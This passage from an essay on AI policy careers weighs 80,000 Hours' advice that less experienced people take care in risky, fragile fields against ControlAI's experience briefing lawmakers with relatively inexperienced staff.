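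The list is hard to act on because it includes warnings against both concentrating power and dispersing it, so nearly every policy falls under at least one. A person choosing between two jobs would need to know which dangers were large, but Schmied, like the earlier authors, did not estimate their size.

### 80,000 Hours' current advice

As of February 2026, an 80,000 Hours article still described AI policy as possibly the organisation's riskiest recommendation. The article asks people to do more checking when more is at stake, so a student running a few university events needs to do little, while someone campaigning for a major change in government policy needs to do a great deal. People who can't find training or build a network in a delicate area may do better to choose a safer problem.

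It gives experienced people nearly the opposite advice. Those who already have the skills and contacts to manage the dangers probably have a comparative advantage in the risky projects that others should avoid, and they can also supervise newcomers. The warning was therefore never meant to keep everyone out of the field, although a nervous reader could easily miss this.

Anyone who finds a neglected approach in a fragile field should try to learn why more experienced people haven't taken it. Those people may know that it failed before, or see a flaw that a newcomer can't. Experienced people had neglected ControlAI's approach, and Alfour said this was because they had misjudged how politicians would react.

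ControlAI's approach also does not fit easily with the advice to train first. Miotti says the staff who began its work with lawmakers had no insider networks and at most a few years of policy experience. However, the organisation gave them a standard briefing and revised it after meetings, which is some of the supervision that 80,000 Hours recommends. Somebody who started one to three years of training in February 2026 would finish between early 2027 and early 2029. 80,000 Hours does not expect people to wait that long in an emergency like COVID-19, but it does not say in its article whether AI has become one.
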